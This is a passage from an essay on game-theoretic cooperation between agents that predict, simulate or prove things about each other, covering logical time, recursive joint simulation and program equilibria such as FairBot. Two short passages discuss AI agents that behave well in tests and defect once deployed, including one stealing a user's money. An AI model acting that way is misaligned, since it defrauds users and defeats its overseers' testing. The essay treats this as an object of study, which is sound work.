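Unequal thinking also matters if the players start differently and Row is an honest copier, because the player who thinks less then determines the outcome for both. Once Column stops, Row keeps copying Column's last decision, so the swapping stops too. If Row starts with C and Column with D, and Column stops at stage 3, Column's last decision is D and both players actually defect. If Column had stopped one stage earlier, both would have cooperated.

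### Earlier stages earn nothing

In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) points out that players of an ordinary repeated game receive a payoff in every round, while players who predict each other receive only one, when they finally act. A provisional decision at stage 4 earns nothing, so why would an agent care about its outcome?

The reply is that stages don't need payoffs of their own. The agent cares about the real payoff, which its provisional decisions affect through the other player's forecasts. It gives up nothing by cooperating at stage 4 unless that turns out to be the stage at which it acts. Paying players only for the final round also need not change their incentives. Kovarik and colleagues prove that, if the players never know which round is the last, this gives the same expected payoffs as an ordinary repeated game averaged per round. They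 use this result to build an exact model, recursive joint simulation, in which players watch a simulation of their own game before they move.

This reply works only for agents that consider how they influence others' forecasts, which myopic agents don't do. In an experiment by Hutter, two myopic learning agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each could predict how the other would act against it. At least one time in a thousand, each agent had to move without predicting, so that the chain of predictions about predictions would end. After every game, the agents adjusted how often they predicted, what they did without a prediction, and how they responded to each predicted move.

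Agents that treated the other's policy as fixed learned to defect, even though they could have learned to copy. When Hutter started them close to a policy of copying, they cooperated at first, but cooperation began to decline after a few hundred adjustments. If the other player almost always copies, cooperating unconditionally is slightly better than copying, because it avoids retaliating against stray defections. But as both agents become more forgiving, each has less to lose by defecting. Hutter then tested agents that considered how their own adjustments would affect the other agent's next adjustment. At the best setting, they almost always ended up cooperating.

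These agents adjusted over a thousand real games, so the experiment doesn't show that imagined rounds can replace real ones. It does suggest that the ability to predict and copy isn't enough for cooperation unless the agents also care what others learn from their behaviour.

### The agents have no common clock

In a repeated game, both players agree on which round they are in and remember the same earlier rounds, but two reasoning agents might not divide their thinking into the same stages. Row's stage 7 might be Column's stage 3, or Column might never consider it.

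The commenter dranorter raised this problem under Demski's post, using the example of the traveller whom the driver has already caught lying. If the two shared a notion of logical time, and knew it, the traveller might prove that he had learned from the failed attempt as easily as people prove they remember a real meeting, by mentioning a small detail or giving an agreed signal. But agents may have no incentive to share such a notion. In Hutter's more formal version of the point, two players who predict each other have separate chains of predictions, and one chain may be longer.

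Some strategies, however, need no common clock. A copier only has to know the latest decision it can forecast for the other player, and it can number the stages however it likes. A player using grim trigger only has to know whether the other player has ever defected. Hutter's agents had separate chains and still learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Turn-taking strategies are harder to preserve. Suppose Row and Column have agreed on the earlier pattern in which Column alone defects in three rounds out of every five. If they disagree about which round this is, Row can't tell a scheduled defection from a betrayal. Randomising doesn't help, because the two chains are independent. The players' real moves are therefore uncorrelated and can't reproduce the coin toss that lets drivers share the gains in Chicken. Players using Oesterheld's one-shot program simulate each other separately,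 and Kovarik and colleagues say that the program can't achieve as broad a set of cooperative outcomes as the folk theorems establish for repeated play.

Hutter also ran the same learning methods in true repeated games with a discount factor of 0.99. The results for the Prisoner's Dilemma were similar to those with mutual prediction. In Chicken, both drivers swerved more often in the repeated game over a wide range of settings. This may be because of the shared history, or because players in the repeated game could respond to both players' previous moves, while with mutual prediction they could respond only to the opponent's predicted move.

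### Forecasts are summaries

Tit-for-tat responds to the other player's previous move, but a forecast such as "Column cooperates with probability 0.9" doesn't contain one. The forecast combines many smaller cases into one number, and the agent may be unable to tell which of them involved defections, or when. Demski raised this worry himself in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, where he wrote that he was not confident in the comparison with repeated games and found this part of it frustrating.

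His partial answer is that some agents, such as the proof-seeking program FairBot, already use a summary as a repeated-game strategy. One can calculate such a program's moves in a series of rounds, and its real move is the one that the rounds settle on. In each round, a statement counts as provable if it was true in every earlier round, so in the first round everything counts as provable. Against an opponent that always defects, FairBot cooperates in the first round because "my opponent cooperates" counts as provable. The statement turns out to be false in that round, so FairBot defects in every later one. Against another FairBot, the statement is true in every round, so both keep cooperating.

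FairBot is therefore playing grim trigger. The only fact it uses about the past is whether the other player has cooperated so far, which is all that grim trigger requires.

The answer seems less convincing for forecasts that are probabilities. A single failure makes a statement unprovable but may barely change an average. If Row's forecast gives equal weight to a hundred smaller games, one defection by Column lowers it from 100% to 99%. Row could punish any forecast below 100%, but she would then punish almost everyone, since learned forecasts are never perfect. If she is more tolerant, Column can defect occasionally without consequences. A forecast that gave most weight to the latest stages would be closer to what tit-for-tat needs, but Demski does not argue that agents forecast this way.

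The Pavlov strategy might suit summaries better. It repeats its last move if things went well and switches if they went badly, so a player needs to know only how well things are going, not what the other player did. In *Pavlov Generalizes*, Demski writes that he had not known about Pavlov, and that his thinking about logical time had assumed something like tit-for-tat was correct.

Pavlov also recovers from a bad start better than copying does. A Pavlov player repeats its move after a good payoff (3 or 5) and switches after a bad one (0 or 1). If Row starts with C and Column with D, Row switches and Column doesn't, so both defect at stage 2. Both then switch, and they cooperate from stage 3 onwards, whereas two copiers would keep swapping moves forever. With these payoffs, however, Pavlov can be exploited. A player who always defects against it gets 5 and 1 alternately, an average of (5 +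 p)/(1 + p) per round at continuation probability p. That is more than the 3 from cooperating whenever p is below 1, though only slightly more when p is high (3.11 at p = 0.9).

An agent that plays Pavlov has to know its own last move as well as the other's. Hutter notes that the strategy therefore has no counterpart for agents that respond only to the other's predicted move. In Demski's picture, an agent could also consult its own earlier stages, which would let it play Pavlov.

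### The stage that acts may know it is the last

Cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can unravel if the players know which round is the last. An agent about to act seems to know that its deliberation has reached the last stage.

Kovarik and colleagues describe a simple case in which players don't cooperate because they know they are real. Two players watch a simulation of themselves playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and then play it for real. The simulated players have no simulation to watch. Players who have watched one therefore know that they are real and that no one will respond to what they do next, so the only equilibrium outcome of the real game is mutual defection.

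One reply is that an agent often can't tell at a given stage whether there will be another. It may continue until it finds a satisfactory answer or something outside forces it to move. The chance of another stage then works like a continuation probability, and by the earlier calculation, tit-for-tat needs that chance to be at least 2/3. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a related change to the ordinary repeated game by assuming that agents need time to compute and that play lasts a limited time instead of a fixed number of rounds.

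This reply has limits. A computer with a fixed budget can't run forever, and if both players know each other's budgets, they know an upper bound on the number of stages. Kavka observed that cooperation unravels if such a bound is common knowledge. An agent that decides for itself when to stop also knows that it has stopped.

A better reply is that Column has other evidence about how Row acts at last stages. Column forecasts her real move from smaller games, in which she also had a last stage. If Row always defects when she knows that no stage will follow, she defected in those games too, and Column may have learned this before it moves. Row's decision at stage 10 comes too late to change what Column does at stage 3, but her general behavior at last stages can affect Column's decision because Column can examine games that show it.

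Whether this gives Row a reason to cooperate depends on whether she chooses an act or a policy. If she chooses an act after seeing that Column will cooperate, defecting gives her 5 instead of 3. If she is updateless, she compares policies as she would have before doing the calculation. Against a Column that can forecast her and responds in kind, defecting at the last stage leads to 1 and cooperating there leads to 3, so she cooperates. This requires Column to tell the two policies apart after only three stages of thinking, when its forecasts may still be poor.

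## Recursive joint simulation: an exact equivalence with repeated games

Row knew at her tenth stage of thought that no further stage would follow, which gave her a reason to defect. Kovarik and colleagues study recursive joint simulation, a set-up in which the players can't tell whether anyone will respond to their move. The players watch copies of themselves play the same game instead of forecasting each other from half-finished reasoning. This makes it possible to prove that a game with one real round is equivalent to a repeated game.

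### Why one simulation is not enough

Suppose a device runs both players' source code in a single simulated round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and shows them the result before they play for real. As in the earlier example, the real players both defect, because they know from seeing a result that they are real and that no one will respond to their moves. The simulated players can choose either move, since their choice no longer affects anyone.

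A test has more effect on an agent that can't recognise it. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives the example of an AI agent that handles a user's money. Investing the money is worth 1 to the agent, and stealing it is worth 3. The user first runs the agent once in simulation. If it steals there, the user never gives it the real money, and it ends up with 0. An agent that could tell the two situations apart would invest in the simulation, steal in reality and get 3. This agent can't tell them apart, so it has to steal with the same probability q in both. Its expected payoff is

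(1 − q) × (1 + 2q)

The first factor is the agent's chance of passing the test, and the second is its average payoff if it passes. The best value of q is 1/4, which gives the agent 9/8. So a single test reduces the probability of stealing from 1 to 1/4. If the user always ran two tests, the first factor would be squared, the best q would be 0, and the agent would never steal. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) includes a more general version, in which the user runs another test after each one with some probability, up to a maximum number.

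### The device

Recursive joint simulation creates the same uncertainty for two players at once by giving the simulated players their own simulation device. Inside each simulation, the players may watch a further simulation before they move. To keep this from going on forever, there is a fixed chance, say 1%, that the device does not run the next simulation. This chance is 1 − p in the notation used earlier.

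A single play goes as follows.

1. The real players arrive. With probability p, the device starts a simulation of their whole situation, including the device itself, and they wait for the result.
2. The simulated players arrive, and their device does the same with the same probability. This continues downwards until a device refuses.
3. The players at the bottom have nothing to watch and move at once.
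4. The players one level up see those moves and then make their own. The players above them see the moves at both lower levels, and so on up to the real players.
5. The real players' moves determine the payoffs. Moves in the simulations earn nothing.

The table shows a play in which the device refuses after two simulations.

| Level | What the players see before moving | Do their moves earn payoffs? | Matching round of a repeated game |
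|---|---|---|---|
| Inner simulation | Nothing | No | 1 |
| Outer simulation | The moves in the inner simulation | No | 2 |
| Reality | The moves in both simulations | Yes | 3 |

Players can count the simulations below them, but they can't tell whether there are any levels above them. For example, players who see no simulation might be at the bottom of a hundred nested simulations, or they might be real players whose device didn't run any.

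The model also assumes that simulated players care only about what happens in reality. If a simulated Row cared about the payoff in her simulated world, she would defect, because the Column in that world moves at the same time as she does and can't respond. She would be like the myopic agents described earlier, which ignore what others learn from their decisions. Kovarik and colleagues contrast their model with philosopher Adam Elga's case in which simulators try to make a villain, Dr. Evil, cooperate by threatening to torture his simulated copies. Such a threat would not influence an agent that cares only about the real world. Kovarik and colleagues expect designers will often want such agents.

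### Why the two games are equivalent

The main theorem is that playing a game once with the device is strategically equivalent to playing it repeatedly with continuation probability p, for any game, any number of players and any p below 1. This means that each combination of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games. The comparison makes sense because a strategy in either game is a rule that takes a list of earlier rounds and gives a move, or a probability for each move. For example, a player can use the rule "Cooperate unless the list shows the other player defecting" whether the list records real rounds or simulated ones.

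The proof uses an intermediate third game. In this game, the players repeat the round with continuation probability p, as usual, but receive a payoff only for the last round, and they don't know which round that is.

This game has the same expected payoffs as the ordinary repeated game. In the ordinary game, round k takes place with probability pᵏ⁻¹. Multiplying by 1 − p, to turn the total into an average per round, gives round k a weight of

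pᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − p)

In the game where only the last round counts, round k counts only if the game lasts exactly k rounds. That takes k − 1 continuations followed by a stop, so its probability is also pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p) (or pᵏ(1 − p) if rounds are numbered from 0). The players make the same moves in round k of both games because they can't base their moves on whether the round is the last. Each round therefore contributes the same amount to the expected payoff in both games.

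The remaining step is to match the last-round game with the device. The deepest simulation is the first to produce any moves, and its players have seen no earlier moves, so it corresponds to round 1. The simulation above it corresponds to round 2, and the real game corresponds to the last round, the only one that has payoffs. In the repeated game, a random draw after each round determines whether there will be another, while the device sets the number of levels at random before anyone moves. This difference doesn't matter to the players, because in both games they know how many rounds came before theirs but not how many will come after. In both games, the probability of a particular sequence of moves lasting k rounds is pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p) times the product of the probabilities that the strategies assign to those moves.

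The device gives every possible result the same probability as the last-round game does, but it matches the ordinary repeated game only in average payoffs. Suppose that p is 0.99 and two players always cooperate. With the device, each player always gets 3. In the ordinary repeated game, scaled in the same way, each gets 0.03 per round, for a total of 0.03 if the game stops after one round and 6 if it lasts for 200. The average total is still 3, and players who maximise expected payoff care only about the average.

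Every combination of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games, so the games have the same Nash equilibria and the folk theorem applies to both. When p is high enough, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an equilibrium of the game with the device, but so are mutual defection and many outcomes that favor one player.

### A refusal rate of 1%

With a 1% chance of refusal, the device runs 99 simulations on average, so the players go through an average of 100 rounds, including the real one. Suppose both use grim trigger and Row has seen no defections. There is a 1% chance that her round is real, in which case defecting brings her 5. Otherwise, the players on the next level will see that she defected. Column will defect there and at every level above, including the real one, where Row can then get at most 1. Her expected payoffs are

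defecting: 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04

cooperating: 3

Cooperation would survive with a much less reliable device, since the earlier threshold for grim trigger lets the device refuse up to half the time. A device that refuses half the time runs only one simulation on average, yet Row still has no reason to defect. Running exactly one simulation every time would not sustain cooperation, because the players would know which level was real, so uncertainty about the number of simulations matters more than the number itself.

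### Two other ways to reach cooperation

Like the traffic light that lets two drivers reach a correlated equilibrium, the device produces chance events that the players can respond to, and it lets them do better than they could by acting separately. But a traffic light can't bring about cooperation in the Dilemma, because one player's choice has no effect on the other's. With the device, Row has to consider that she may be in a simulation, where her move can change what Column does in reality.

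Kovarik and colleagues argue that their mechanism differs from superrationality, another route to cooperation, in which copies reason that they will choose alike. With the device, Column need not resemble Row, as long as it can see what she did and respond. Superrationality also generally relies on the view that one should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, a view many decision theorists reject. Players with the device can cooperate whichever view they hold, because simulated moves causally affect real ones.

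The two routes also differ in that greater similarity can rule out the bad outcome, while a higher p cannot. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) analyses equilibria between similar players, using a number b from 0 to 1 for the degree of similarity. In one class of Prisoner's Dilemmas, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above a threshold, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below it. In the paper's stag hunt example, hunting the stag is the only symmetric equilibrium when b is above 3/5. In the repeated Dilemma, by contrast, defecting in every round is an equilibrium at any p.

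### What a player inside should believe

The theorem compares expected payoffs from the outside, before play begins. A player who is already inside the game has to decide how likely it is that she is real. Suppose Row finds herself next to Column, looking at a record of m nested simulations. Kovarik and colleagues show that the probability of exactly n levels above her is

pⁿ × (1 − p)

Row's level and the m levels below it exist only if the device has run at least m simulations, which happens with probability pᵐ. If there are also n levels above her, the device has run exactly n + m simulations, which happens with probability pⁿ⁺ᵐ(1 − p). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the formula, and m drops out. With a 1% refusal rate, Row should therefore assign a 1% probability to being real whether she has watched no simulations or 500.

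The same formula gives the probability that an ordinary repeated game will last exactly n more rounds. The equivalence therefore also holds from Row's own perspective, and she should give the possible later effects of her move the same weight as a player in the middle of a repeated game would.

Philosophers disagree about how to form self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about where or when one is. The standard test case is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Thirders answer 1/3, because one waking in three follows heads. Halfers answer 1/2, because she knew beforehand that she would wake and so has learned nothing about the coin. Halfers disagree among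 themselves about what Beauty should believe if she then learns that this is her first waking. Double halfers keep the probability of heads at 1/2, whereas single halfers raise it to 2/3.

Generalised versions of thirding and double halfing both give the formula for Row's position. Kovarik and colleagues call these methods regular, because they agree with ordinary conditional probability whenever a player never faces the same information twice in one play. Single halfing is not regular, because it favours possibilities in which the player makes fewer choices, even in games where nobody forgets anything. For example, if a fair coin decides whether a game lasts one round or two, a single halfer who sees that it is the first round gives only a 1/3 probability to a second round.

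With a 1% refusal rate, a single halfer who had seen no simulations would put the chance of being real at about 21%. That is too low to undermine cooperation, since defecting against grim trigger would have an expected payoff of about 1.9 instead of 3. The player would have the same odd belief in the first round of an ordinary repeated game, so the example seems to be more of a problem for single halfing than for the equivalence.

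Thirders and double halfers can agree here because the players are not absentminded when they move. An absentminded player faces the same information more than once in a play. The agent that might steal the user's money is absentminded because it can't tell its test from its real task. Row's situation differs at each level because the number of simulations below her changes. For example, at most one level in any play has exactly seven simulations below it.

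Absentmindedness returns if the players have to consent before each simulation runs, because they haven't yet seen how many levels will follow. Different methods of forming beliefs can then give them different beliefs, and the choice of method interacts with the choice of decision theory. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) discusses two equilibrium concepts for a forgetful player. One combines double halfing with evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it is evidence for. The other combines thirding with causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it causes.

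The players can still cooperate when simulation requires consent, by adopting strategies that always agree to a simulation and treat the other player's refusal as a defection. If they announce whether they consent before moving, the punishment can begin at once. A player who declines in the Dilemma then faces a defecting opponent and gets at most 1. The formula for the number of levels above still holds when the players choose their moves, as long as they use a regular method.

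### Limited budgets

A real device would have limited time and computing power. The probability of another simulation might also fall with depth, for instance because a human operator has to start each one and may lose patience. Let p₀ be the probability that the real players get a simulation to watch, p₁ the probability that the players in that simulation get one, and so on. As long as the recursion is certain to end eventually, the game is still equivalent to a repeated one, but the rounds have different weights:

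- round 1: 1 − p₀
- round 2: p₀ × (1 − p₁)
- round 3: p₀ × p₁ × (1 − p₂)

As before, each later round's weight is the probability that it turns out to be the real one. Suppose the device can run at most three simulations, each with probability 0.8 if the previous one ran. The four probabilities of running another simulation are then 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.

| Simulations the players have watched | Matching round | Weight of the round | Chance that players who have watched this many are real |
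|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.128 | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.512 | 100% |

The last column comes from dividing each weight by the sum of that weight and all later ones. For players who have watched two simulations, this is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.512), or 20%.

If the players know the budget, cooperation in the Dilemma breaks down as it does in any repeated game with a known last round. Players who have watched three simulations know that they are real, so they defect, and by backward induction so do players who have watched fewer. An 80% chance of another level would be ample for grim trigger to sustain cooperation if it applied at every depth, but the chance is zero once the budget is used up.

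Making the simulations more reliable doesn't help. If the device always runs three simulations and then stops, the probabilities are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the weights are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The players always know which level is real, so they are effectively playing the original one-shot game. At most, they could use random moves in the simulations as a shared coin toss, for instance to decide which driver swerves in Chicken. In 2024, Kovarik and colleagues equated this case with an ordinary repeated game of fixed length, but they corrected this in a 2026 revision. Players earn something in every round of an ordinary fixed-length game, but here they earn something only in the fourth.

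A limited budget can still be useful in games with several equilibria. Suppose the Dilemma has a third move, quitting, which gives both players 0 if either of them chooses it. The single round now has two equilibria in which both players make the same move for certain. If both defect, each gets 1, and if both quit, each gets 0. Let the device run at most one simulation, with probability 0.8, and let the players follow this plan:

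- Players who have watched nothing cooperate.
- Players who have watched a simulation defect if both simulated players cooperated, and quit otherwise.

Players who have watched a simulation know that they are real, but they have no reason to depart from the plan, because defecting is the best response to defecting and no move does better than quitting against a player who quits. For a player who has watched nothing, the expected payoffs are

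cooperating: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4

defecting: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1

The player therefore cooperates, and each side gets 1.4 on average, compared with 1 from mutual defection in the one-shot game. As in ordinary repeated games of fixed length, the threat works because the single round has more than one equilibrium.

### Can a simulation pass for reality?

If players could tell that they were real, they would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the simulations would lose their influence. Some might object that no simulation could be convincing, because simulated consciousness is not real consciousness and a conscious agent can tell which it has. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether this is true of humans, but they doubt that it applies to AI agents. An AI agent receives everything it knows about its surroundings as a stream of bits, which a simulation can in principle reproduce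 exactly. Even if advanced AI systems could tell the difference, the model would still apply to the much simpler agents that people have long used for narrow tasks.

The practical objection seems more serious. A capable agent might expose flaws in the simulation with a randomly chosen experiment. Kovarik and colleagues reply that agents cannot run such experiments in some settings. Suppose Alice and Bob would each give generously to a charity if the other did, but each worries that the other will take advantage. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each of them. Alice and Bob each give Cecile a program that takes the results of the nested simulations as a list of numbers and returns an amount to donate. Cecile runs the recursive procedure on her computer and donates the amounts returned at the top level. Unless the programs can exploit a security flaw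 to get extra information, they cannot distinguish the real run from the simulated ones.

This case is clear, but it may also be unusually easy. Cecile's computer does the same calculation it would do to play out a repeated game between the two programs, and the last round is real only because Cecile pays out the result. Kovarik and colleagues think the simulation quickly becomes harder as the agents interact more with the world. If the programs had to make the payments from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, for example, Cecile would need convincing copies of the banks' systems.

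People who test AI systems face a similar problem. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models a possibly misaligned AI that behaves well in testing so that its developers will deploy it. If the AI can't distinguish testing from deployment, then once deployed it is like an agent that can't remember having completed the tests. Both this setup and recursive joint simulation depend on making the real situation look like one of the earlier ones, but the comparison is only partial because the evaluator is not another player watching a simulation of the same game.

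### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem establishes an exact equivalence only for players with this kind of device, so it doesn't establish Demski's claim, which covers any agents that reason about each other. One difference is that every simulation the players observe in the model contains full copies of them, who think as carefully as the real players, while the early stages in Demski's account contain less finished versions.

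The device also uses chance to hide when the game ends. An agent that deliberates on its own may know which stage is its last, and the theorem gives it no reason to think that its final decision might be simulated.

One might try to extend the result by treating every accurate prediction of an agent as a simulation that the agent might be in. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines this idea for problems like Newcomb's. A causal decision theorist who might be the predictor's simulation has a reason to take only the closed box, because doing so could cause the predictor to fill it. Combining causal decision theory with thirding over such simulations can recover the policy that looks best in advance. But in some problems, where the environment responds abruptly to small changes in the agent's policy, no reasonable way of forming self-locating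 beliefs always makes causal decision theory compatible with that policy.

Finally, the theorem requires one simulation that both players can see. This gives them a shared record of earlier rounds, which agents predicting each other separately may lack. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could run the simulation. The players could also run it together using cryptography, so that nobody would learn anything if either player departed from the procedure.

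Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a shared source of random numbers can replace a central device. Each program uses the same numbers to work out how many earlier rounds there are, then simulates how all the programs would play in those rounds. This restores the common record, so the full folk theorem holds again. They also prove that without shared randomness, programs that learn about each other only by simulation can't support every outcome that program games allow in general.

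## Programs that run or prove things about each other

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Every program receives the source code of the others and outputs a move, and the moves determine the players' payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no player could do better by submitting a different program. The programs have to find out about each other by themselves, as the agents in Demski's proposal do, whereas in recursive joint simulation a device shows the agents a record of earlier rounds.

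The simplest program that achieves cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Column submits this program, Row gets 3 by submitting it too and at most 1 by submitting anything else. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld dates the idea to about 1984 and says that later authors reinvented it several times. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots defect against each other if one player's code has even an extra space.

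A program would be less fragile if it responded to what its opponent does instead of how its opponent's code is written. Row's program could simulate Column's program playing against it and copy Column's move. This works if only Row does it, because Column then gets cooperation whenever Column's program cooperates. If both do it, Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's again, and neither ever outputs a move.

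### Copying with a chance of stopping

Oesterheld's remedy is the ε-grounded FairBot, the one-shot relative of tit-for-tat mentioned earlier. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies the resulting move.

When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations has a chance ε of ending at every level, so it ends with probability 1. The program at the bottom cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up to the real players. Only one of the two programs needs the chance of stopping, and the other can always copy.

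How large ε can be before a rival program gains by defecting depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 for a table in which the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. The following calculation, which is not Oesterheld's, finds the limit for the Dilemma table used here.

Suppose Column submits the ε-grounded FairBot, and Row submits a program that cooperates against it with probability q. No other feature of Row's program matters, because Column runs it at most once, with fresh random numbers, and copies the result. Column therefore cooperates with probability

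c = ε + (1 − ε)q

independently of what Row's program does in the real game. Row's expected payoff is

3qc + 5(1 − q)c + (1 − q)(1 − c) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q²

This equals 3 if Row always cooperates (q = 1) and 1 + 4ε if Row always defects (q = 0), so constant defection gains nothing when ε is at most 1/2. But a program that defects only occasionally can gain at lower values of ε.

| Row's program | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.5 |
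|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates with probability 5/6 | 2.96 | 3.02 | 3.07 |
| Always defects | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3 |

To find the exact limit, suppose Row defects with a tiny probability d. Column almost certainly cooperates when Row defects, so Row gains about 2d on average. Column's simulation shows a defection with probability (1 − ε)d, and Row loses 3 each time it does. Row therefore has no reason to defect if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, or ε ≤ 1/3. Below this limit, defecting more often doesn't help, because Column then defects more often too, and defecting against a defector gains Row only 1 instead of 2. In Oesterheld's table, defecting gains 1 whatever the other player does, so rare and constant defection have the same limit.

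If we read 1 − ε as the continuation probability p, these limits become p ≥ 1/2 and p ≥ 2/3. These are exactly the thresholds at which a player facing tit-for-tat stops gaining by always defecting and by defecting once, respectively. A constant defector also gets the same payoff in both settings, 1 + 4ε against the program and 5 − 4p against tit-for-tat.

A smaller ε requires more computing time. The average number of nested simulations between two copies is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 2 at the limit of 1/3 and 99 when ε is 1%. But a larger ε lets a constant defector score more against the program, 2.33 when ε is 1/3 compared with 1.04 when it is 1%. Filan found the long exchanges between cooperating copies wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could detect the pattern, draw the number of levels at random and skip the simulations.

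The program also cooperates with an opponent that would have cooperated anyway, so it gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Oesterheld is not sure this is a mistake. Column might choose at random from a list of programs. The first always cooperates, the second does whatever Row's program does against the first, and so on. If Row's program meets the unconditional cooperator, it may be inside a simulation that determines Column's actual move. Filan objected that most things an agent encounters are not strategic, and that people do enter naive programs in tournaments. Oesterheld accepted that a tournament entry should try to exploit them, and guessed that perhaps 30% of entries do nothing useful.

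### Proof instead of simulation

The original FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Löb's theorem keeps two copies of it from getting stuck as two simulators would, each waiting for the other's result. By this theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P.

Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from the source code, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P. The programs find the proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Slepnev.

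This FairBot searches all possible proofs, which no real computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of the theorem for programs with limited memory and speed. Oesterheld told Filan that two programs still cooperate if each searches proofs up to a sufficient length, even if the lengths differ.

The stage rule introduced earlier makes it possible to work out such a program's move without finding any proofs. Under this rule, a statement counts as provable at a given stage if it was true at every earlier stage, so every statement counts as provable at stage 1, which has no earlier stages. The moves of programs like FairBot stop changing after a finite number of stages, and the move a program settles on is the one it actually plays.

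The table applies the rule to FairBot and to two other programs from *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*. RaifBot cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. ContrarianBot, as before, cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will cooperate.

| Stage | FairBot against itself | FairBot against a constant defector | RaifBot against itself | ContrarianBot against itself |
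|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| 2 | C, C | D, D | D, D | C, C |
| 3 and later | C, C | D, D | D, D | C, C |

RaifBot sounds more generous than FairBot but defects against itself. Every statement counts as provable at stage 1, including the statement that RaifBot's copy defects. RaifBot therefore defects, which makes the statement true at every later stage. ContrarianBot's column shows why its cooperation with its copy is true but unprovable. At stage 1 the statement "ContrarianBot cooperates with its copy" counts as provable, so ContrarianBot defects and the statement is false. From stage 2 on, the statement is true but no longer counts as provable, because it was false at stage 1.

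### How far FairBot resembles grim trigger

FairBot's column against the constant defector shows the grim-trigger pattern described earlier. Demski remarks in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that one of the best available models of how updateless agents might agree to cooperate is therefore a disguised form of grim trigger.

FairBot is also as unforgiving as grim trigger. Against FairBot, ContrarianBot defects at the first two stages and cooperates from the third on, so its real move is to cooperate. FairBot still defects because of the early defections, and gets 5. But it would also defect against an otherwise cooperative opponent that had a minor early lapse.

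FairBot and grim trigger differ in their payoffs. Grim trigger sustains cooperation only if the continuation probability p is at least 1/2, because a player who defects collects 5 once before the punishment starts. FairBot has no such threshold. Only the settled move earns a payoff, so a rival gains nothing by defecting at any single stage. If the rival settles on defection, so does FairBot. Barasz and colleagues call FairBot unexploitable for this reason, assuming that its proof system proves nothing false. In this respect FairBot resembles grim trigger in a game with p arbitrarily close to 1.

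FairBot looks for a proof. The stages are a method for working out whether one exists, and FairBot does not go through them itself. This avoids the problem that two reasoning agents may have no common clock. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different proof systems. One system may even contain an axiom that contradicts the other system, as long as both can prove a suitable common core of statements.

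A player using grim trigger chooses to cooperate first, whereas FairBot cooperates at stage 1 because every statement then counts as provable. RaifBot defects at stage 1 for the same reason. A designer who wants cooperation therefore has to make the program cooperate when it finds a proof. As Oesterheld pointed out to Filan, the labels "cooperate" and "defect" have no meaning in the logic, so swapping them in FairBot's code produces a program that defects against a copy of itself.

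A player in a real repeated game can defect once to find out whether the opponent is an unconditional cooperator. FairBot cannot run this test, and it cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect against them. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent defects against a constant defector. Barasz and colleagues also prove that no program of this logical type can cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator without some such reference to a third party. PrudentBot therefore uses information that the history of a two-player repeated game does not contain.

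The simulating and proving programs can also cooperate with each other, as when FairBot plays an ε-grounded FairBot. If FairBot cooperates, so does the simulator, whether it cooperates immediately or simulates FairBot and copies its move. FairBot can therefore use Löb's theorem to prove that the simulator cooperates, much as it would against its own copy. The simulator cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε, so a PrudentBot that requires near-certain defection in that case will defect against the simulator. Oesterheld shows that PrudentBot does cooperate with the simulator if its test allows for this error. CliqueBot and each of these programs defect against each other.

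### What source-code matching can sustain

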